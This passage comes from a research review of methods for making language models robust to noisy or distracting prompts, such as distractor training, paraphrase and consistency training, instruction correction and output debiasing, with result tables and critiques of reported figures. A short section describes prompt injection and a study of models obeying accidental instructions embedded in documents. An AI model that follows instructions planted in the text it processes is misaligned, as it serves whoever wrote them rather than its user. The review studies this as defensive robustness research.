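| Hard | 82.3 | 78.0 | 4.4 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Mixture | 78.1 | 73.2 | 4.9 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

Training on hard distractors removed nine-tenths of the drop in accuracy without lowering accuracy on clean problems. Training on light or medium distractors also made the drop small, but it lowered accuracy on clean problems by 13 to 15 points. Training on a few distractors largely carried over to problems with many. The model trained on light distractors scored 67.2 per cent on light test problems and 60.6 per cent on hard ones.

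The researchers say that training with distractors also helps "out of distribution", by which they mean on longer problems. The same program generated every distractor, using the same sentence patterns. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model that has learned to ignore irrelevant supermarkets in these problems would also ignore a random document.

*Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) comes closer to testing this. The models answered questions using retrieved documents, and some had been trained with distractors among those documents. The tests replaced four of five relevant documents with distractors, left out the step that ranks documents by relevance, or supplied 20 documents instead of 5. Training helped with the type of noise it included, but not necessarily with the other changes, even though they all involved retrieved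 documents.

Lee and colleagues compared ways of training on a mixture of random documents, chats and hard negatives. Supervised training taught the model to reproduce given answers. Reinforcement learning had it generate its own answers and rewarded correct ones. Another version also rewarded it for quoting or paraphrasing the useful part of the prompt while reasoning. The table again gives ordinary averages.

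| Model | Distractor | Before training | Supervised | Reward for answer | Reward for answer and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random document | 46.6 | 31.9 | 47.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Random chat | 43.0 | 25.9 | 45.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard negative | 34.4 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random document | 52.6 | 37.9 | 53.3 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random chat | 53.7 | 39.1 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
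| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hard negative | 50.3 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

Supervised training seriously damaged performance, which the researchers attribute to the models forgetting existing skills. That may explain the contrast with the mathematics experiment, where the training and test problems were of the same type. Rewarding the model for finding the useful text worked best, and of these methods it comes closest to teaching relevance directly. It reduced the share of reasoning that went wrong because of distractors. Some of the gain probably came from general improvement, since performance on clean prompts rose too. The published gain of 55 per cent for Qwen3-4B with random documents is also too high, because the harmonic mean of the model's dataset scores rose by only about 25 per cent.

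The tests used new texts but the same three kinds of distractor as the training, so they don't measure transfer to a new kind.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, did test kinds of cue that were not used in training. They trained two models to give the same answer with and without a cue such as "I believe the answer is B", which turns the ignoring condition into a training objective. The four methods they compared matched the models' output text, internal activations, attention or rate of giving the suggested answer across the two versions of the prompt. All four weakened the trained cue, and two removed at least three-quarters of its harmful effect on Gemma-2-2B. The benefit was smaller for five other kinds of cue, including irrelevant facts and arguments. On Llama-3.1-8B, matching the output text barely changed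 the effect of these other cues.

The cue's position also mattered. Every training cue came before the question. Among cues that were initially equally strong, matching activations removed 82 per cent of the harmful effect on Llama when the cue came before the answer options, but only 17 per cent when it came after them.

The models also stopped following correct cues to about the same extent as wrong ones. They had learned to give cues less weight in general rather than to judge whether each one was useful. Unlike ordinary distractors, cues point to an answer, but the same problem could arise with other added text. For example, a model trained to ignore extra sentences in mathematics problems might ignore one it needs.

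### Text that tries to redirect the model

Some added text contains its own instruction. If an attacker wrote it, this is prompt injection, a security problem in which the attacker can adapt to any defence. Such instructions can also appear by accident, as when a document the user wants translated includes an editor's note saying "revise this paragraph". *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested accidental instructions and found that larger models could be worse at ignoring them. Without explicit reasoning, the pass rate was 66.0 per cent for the smallest Qwen3 model and 37.6 per cent for the largest. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate from 54.0 to 66.0 per cent on the prompt format used in training, and from 60.0 to 75.5 per cent when the real instruction was in the system prompt, which the developer writes. Training on paraphrase pairs or random strings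 doesn't give a model practice in deciding which of two instructions to follow.

### The missing test of paraphrase training

Published tests of paraphrase-trained models provide little evidence about fluent distractors. *Hallucination-R1* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on difficult paraphrases and tested it on rewordings from four different generators. *RoParQ* (2025) trained models to reason consistently about paraphrased questions and measured how much their accuracy varied between versions of a question. Sadrieh and Štefánik used rewordings and changes of prompt structure. None of these tests added irrelevant sentences, so the evidence that paraphrase-only training helps with distractors comes from Yan and colleagues' work with random strings.

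Researchers could test this directly by adding an irrelevant sentence to each instruction and comparing the accuracy drops of CoIN and the control trained without the contrastive loss. They could then repeat the test with the sentence in the input instead. If CoIN works by making the model rely less on the instruction, it should reduce the drop only when the sentence is in the instruction. If it teaches the model to recognise irrelevant text, it should reduce the drop in both cases.

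## Whether paraphrases alone do as well as mixed noise or other methods

A direct comparison would train copies of one model on paraphrases alone and on mixed noise, then test both on a kind of noise that neither was trained on. The code-generation study came close by comparing sentence-level noise with a mixture of nine methods, but the mixture included every kind of noise in the test. Other researchers have compared paraphrase training with simpler uses of the same paraphrases, or tried repairing the instruction or the model's output instead.

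### Paraphrases with and without an added objective

Sadrieh and Štefánik asked whether paraphrase training needs a special loss at all. Using the four Llama and Qwen models described earlier, they compared four ways of arranging wordings into training batches:

- Single: one wording per dataset, as in ordinary instruction tuning
- Shuffled: all wordings, mixed at random
- Together: every wording of an example in the same batch
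- Separate: only one wording in each batch

They also trained the models with CoIN and with the consistency loss that Qiang and colleagues had used for voice assistants, this time on rewordings only. The scores below measure overlap with the correct answers on new tasks. They are averages over the four models, calculated from the published results.

| Training | Average wording | Best wording | Worst wording |
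|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 56.7 | 68.3 | 36.3 |
| Shuffled | 59.9 | 68.7 | 41.5 |
| Together | 59.6 | 68.0 | 44.1 |
| Separate | 59.9 | 69.1 | 44.2 |
| Consistency loss | 59.0 | 68.4 | 40.9 |
| CoIN | 58.9 | 67.9 | 42.6 |

Training on several wordings of each instruction helped, mostly by raising the score on the worst-performing wording. Neither of the two added losses improved on plain training with separate batches. Longer training explains little of the benefit. On the two smaller models, five passes through the single-wording data added 1 point to the average score, while training on several wordings in separate batches added 5.2 points.

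Some individual results differ from the averages. CoIN had the highest average score on Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3.1-8B, only CoIN scored higher than single-wording training on the worst wording (53.0 versus 51.9).

Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend putting different wordings in separate batches because of the conflict described earlier, in which 18 to 20 per cent of the size of the updates cancels out when one batch contains all the wordings. The scores support this advice only weakly. Combining the wordings lowered the best wording's score, but the worst wording's score was almost the same as with separate batches. On the two smaller models, combining them gave the highest worst-case scores of any method.

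The consistency loss is meant to make the model's output probabilities similar across different wordings of a request, but it did so only on familiar tasks. On Llama-3.2-1B, the divergence between these probabilities was 0.024 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.032 after shuffled training and 0.109 after single-wording training. On new tasks it was 0.088, higher than with either of the other methods. This may explain why the same loss did so well for Qiang and colleagues, whose test requests closely resembled their training data.

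None of these methods removed most of the sensitivity to wording. Training on all the wordings together left the smallest gap, but the best wording still scored 24 points more than the worst. Worked examples in the prompt are an alternative to training. With four of them, the untuned Qwen3-8B averaged 66.0, close to the best trained version, but the untuned Llama models scored far below their trained versions. The examples came from the test tasks and included correct answers, which the trained models never saw.

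*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) also found that an alignment term added little to a method that needs no correct answers. The model answers each question under 4 to 15 prompt templates. If more than half of the templates produce the same answer, training uses that answer as the target for all of them. The alignment term pulls the output probabilities of the less confident or dissenting templates towards those of the most confident templates in the majority.

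They measured agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen templates lead to the same answer. If eight of ten templates lead to "yes" and two to "no", agreement is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or 0.64. The table shows the average change in percentage points from the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct across 11 datasets. Swarm distillation, an earlier method, trains the model to bring its predictions for all templates closer to their average.

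| Training | Agreement | F1 | Spread of F1 between templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer only | +11.68 | +8.36 | −3.05 |
| Majority answer and alignment | +11.62 | +8.94 | −3.29 |
| Swarm distillation | −0.38 | +1.40 | −0.47 |

The majority answer accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Part of the gain in F1 probably comes from training on the task itself, since the baseline is an untrained model.

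The method depends on the majority answer being right. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the majority answers had an F1 score of only 1.2 on the validation examples. Training raised agreement on WiC from 85.0 to 87.0 per cent but lowered F1 from 11.5 to 10.0, so agreement alone is a poor measure of robustness.

### Correcting the instruction before use

A developer can repair a noisy instruction instead of changing the model. Agrawal and colleagues compared this approach with representation alignment on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large. They used six instructions for each of three GLUE datasets, which cover grammar, sentiment and whether a passage answers a question.

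In self-correction, the model is given a damaged instruction and three example repairs, and it tries to reconstruct the original without changing the answer labels. The iterative version feeds the result back to the model until the text stops changing, for up to five rounds. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate corrector on 2,882 pairs of damaged and clean texts.

The alignment method used the same pairs. It trained small additional matrices to bring the vector from the middle of the model for a damaged text closer to the one for the clean version. Unlike CoIN, it had no negative examples and no loss for generating answers.

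They tried two other repairs. One generated five corrected versions of the instruction and took a majority vote over the resulting answers. The other, perplexity smoothing, replaced important words with ones that made the instruction more predictable to GPT-2. These are the performance drop rates:

| Method | Word substitution | Typos |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.174 | 0.077 |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.182 | 0.110 |
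| Vote over five corrections | 0.130 | 0.037 |
| Representation alignment | 0.113 | 0.053 |
| Self-correction, once | 0.130 | 0.016 |
| Self-correction, repeated | 0.125 | 0.015 |
| Fine-tuned corrector, repeated | 0.072 | 0.030 |

The best method depends on the noise. Repeated self-correction removed 81 per cent of the loss from typos but only 28 per cent of the loss from word substitution. Alignment removed about a third of each. The fine-tuned corrector had the best average, removing about 60 per cent of each, but its drop rate on typos was double that of the untrained corrector.

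This fits the earlier point that substituted words are harder to recover than misspelt ones. In one of the example repairs, the noise had turned "the given pair of sentences" into "the made coupling of condemns". "Condemns" is a synonym of "sentences" only in the legal sense, so a corrector can hardly recover the original without information about how such instructions are usually worded. Here, the intact answer labels and the examples of similar benchmark instructions helped. The corrector might do less well on ordinary users' requests, which vary more.

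All three examples in the self-correction prompt show word substitutions, yet the method worked best on typos, so the ability to correct spelling must come mostly from the model's earlier training. This is evidence that a model can handle noise its developer never listed, although it comes from asking the model to repair text, not from training on paraphrases.

The fine-tuned corrector and the alignment method had no such test, because their training pairs came from 11 attack methods that included TextFooler and DeepWordBug, which produced the test noise. The pairs also included machine paraphrases and appended text, and 88 per cent of them were general text instead of instructions. The modest result for alignment is therefore evidence about one form of mixed-noise training, but it is little evidence about CoIN or paraphrase-only training.

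Correction only slightly reduced accuracy on clean instructions. The average was 80.1 per cent without treatment, 80.0 with self-correction, 79.8 with alignment and 79.1 with the fine-tuned corrector. The main drawback is extra computation. When one instruction serves a whole dataset, a developer can correct it once, but an assistant would have to correct every new request. The system must also identify where the instruction ends, because on the grammar dataset, correcting the sentence under test would change the right answer.

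### Correcting the model's output

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, make the correction at the other end. They found that random noise often shifts a model's internal values and output scores in a consistent direction. Their method, debiasing, estimates this shift and subtracts it:

- Corrected score = original score − predicted shift

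Suppose a positive score means "yes" and noise lowers every score by 3. A prompt that should score 2 then scores −1, and the model wrongly answers "no". Adding 3 to the score corrects this. But the system also adds 3 to the scores of clean prompts, so a clean prompt that correctly scores −2 would end up at 1, and the model would wrongly answer "yes".

To reduce such errors, the main version predicts a different shift for each prompt from the model's internal representation of it. It does this with a linear regression trained on clean prompts and their noisy versions, without needing the correct answers. This adds almost no computation when running the model.

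The researchers tested two groups of noise on classification tasks. Format noise changed the layout of the prompt, such as its numbering and separators. Text noise added keyboard typos, invisible characters and markup. They kept only tasks on which the model did well with clean prompts and lost accuracy to noise. The table gives averages over tasks, calculated from the published results for each task. They are in points of balanced accuracy, which weights each answer class equally.

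| Noise | Model | Loss from noise | Gain on noisy prompts | Change on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9 | 13.9 | −4.4 |
| Format | Olmo-3-7B | 15.4 | 10.6 | −3.3 |
| Format | Qwen3-8B | 17.0 | 16.1 | −2.7 |
| Text | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.7 | 11.1 | −13.4 |
| Text | Olmo-3-7B | 23.0 | 11.2 | −11.4 |
| Text | Qwen3-8B | 2.4 | 2.3 | −1.0 |

Zhou and colleagues report that debiasing recovered only 20 per cent of the performance Llama lost to format noise. That figure averages the percentage recovered on each task, and one task with a small initial loss counts as −170 per cent. Debiasing recovered about 60 per cent of the points Llama lost.

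The damage to clean prompts matters more. With text noise, Llama gained 11.1 points on noisy prompts and lost 13.4 on clean ones, so its overall accuracy would rise only if more than about 55 per cent of prompts were noisy. For format noise, the threshold is about 24 per cent. An additional penalty can limit the damage, and on one task some settings did not reduce clean accuracy. Self-correction caused almost no loss of clean accuracy in tests by Agrawal and colleagues, though their noise and tasks were different.

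Debiasing cannot help in every case. If noise moves a "yes" from 2 to 0.5 and a "no" from −2 to −0.5, both answers are closer to the threshold, and any single shift that protects one endangers the other. Debiasing also has nothing to repair when noise happens to improve accuracy. The researchers observed both situations. On one task outside the selected set, format noise had lowered Llama's accuracy by only 3.2 points, but debiasing lowered it by 28.9 points on clean prompts and 24.6 on noisy ones.

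They also expect the method to work best when the model's representations of a task vary in only a few directions, as they did here. Most of the tests covered only the first token of the answer. In preliminary tests of longer answers with Qwen, correcting the first layer recovered between 63 and 123 per cent of the loss, while correcting layer 32 worsened performance on all four tasks.

### Claims that robustness carries over

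In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained on a mix of typos, deleted words, synonyms and paraphrases. They conclude that their training can support robustness "beyond the perturbations and datasets observed during fine-tuning". But they put the noise in articles that the model had to summarise, not in the instruction, so their result is weaker evidence that mixed-noise training helps with noisy instructions.

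Their method tries to protect each part of a summary, since one wrong name or number can spoil a summary that otherwise barely changes. It divides the outputs for clean and noisy articles into segments at punctuation marks, matches segments with similar vectors, and measures how far each clean segment has drifted. If d is the drift of a segment, the loss is:

- Segment loss = average of d + (1/β) × log Σ e^(βd)

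The constant β controls how much the largest drift counts. With drifts of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the average is 0.3, but if β is 10, the other term is about 0.7, so the worst segment dominates the loss. A further penalty limits how far fine-tuning moves the model from its original weights.

The evidence for transfer comes from training BART, a small summarisation model, on one dataset and testing it on another. Li and colleagues combine several measures into a risk score, where lower is better. SMART and R3F are general methods for robust fine-tuning.

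| Training data | Test data | R3F | SMART | Segment method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | PubMed (medicine) | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| XSum (news) | CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The experiment used new datasets but the same three kinds of noise as in training, so it is evidence of transfer to new articles and not to new noise. Four-fifths of the risk score also depends on how similar a model's summaries of the clean and noisy versions of an article are. A model that wrote the same poor summary for both would do well on that part.

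On familiar datasets, the method had no clear advantage over SMART. Its risk score was slightly worse on CNN/DailyMail and about the same on XSum. When T5 summarised medical papers, typos lowered the overlap with reference summaries by 32 per cent with the method and by 5 per cent with SMART.

Li and colleagues also report that the average performance drop on CNN/DailyMail was 81 per cent smaller than SMART's. This is based on an average drop of 0.12 per cent, in which changes in opposite directions cancel. If direction is ignored, the three changes average 0.26 per cent, and the reduction is about 60 per cent. SMART's average drop was already below 1 per cent.

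The other studies tested on new examples of a kind of noise used in training. Hejabi and colleagues trained on 5 or 10 of the 15 templates for each of three inference datasets and tested on 5 others. Accuracy and agreement generally rose with more training templates. In a separate test, training on one dataset raised F1 on another in 74 of 80 pairs. They acknowledge that they did not test character-, word- or sentence-level edits. Zhou and colleagues kept separate layouts for testing format noise, but used the same kinds of text noise in training and testing.

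Mixed noise passed a stricter test in Karpukhin and colleagues' translation experiment, as did paraphrase-only training in Yan and colleagues' experiment on Alpaca. The experiments used different models and tasks, so they cannot show which approach transfers better.

### The studies side by side

In this table, "unseen" refers to the kind of noise. The studies use different measures, so the sizes of their results can't be compared between rows.

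| Study | Training noise | Test noise | Unseen? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Paraphrases | Typos, word substitution, random strings | Yes | CoIN scored 3.0 to 4.4 points above training without the contrastive loss |
| Sadrieh and Štefánik | Rewordings and changes of prompt structure | The same kinds, on new tasks | No | Plain training mostly matched or beat CoIN and the consistency loss |
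| Hejabi and colleagues | Prompt templates | Familiar and new templates | No | Agreement rose by 11.6 points over the untrained model |
| Agrawal and colleagues, self-correction | None; three examples of word substitution in the prompt | Typos, word substitution | Typos only | Removed 81% of the loss from typos and 28% from substitutions |
| Agrawal and colleagues, fine-tuned corrector | Eleven attack methods | Typos, word substitution | No | Removed about 60% of each loss |
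| Agrawal and colleagues, alignment | Eleven attack methods | Typos, word substitution | No | Removed about a third of each loss |
| Zhou and colleagues | Format noise or text noise | The same group | No | Recovered about half or more of the loss, at a cost to clean accuracy |
| Li and colleagues | Typos and deletions, synonyms, paraphrases | The same kinds, in new datasets | No | Lower risk score than SMART or R3F |
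| Alajrami and colleagues | Six kinds, mixed | The same six | No | Mostly gained less than a point on noisy prompts |
| Liu, Foundjem and colleagues | Nine kinds, mixed | The same nine | No | Gained half a point on noisy prompts over clean training |
| Belinkov and Bisk | Full scrambles and keyboard typos | Natural errors | Yes | French BLEU of 18.7, against 17.4 after clean training |
| Karpukhin and colleagues | Four letter edits, mixed | Natural errors | Partly | German BLEU rose from 12.5 to 23.3 |
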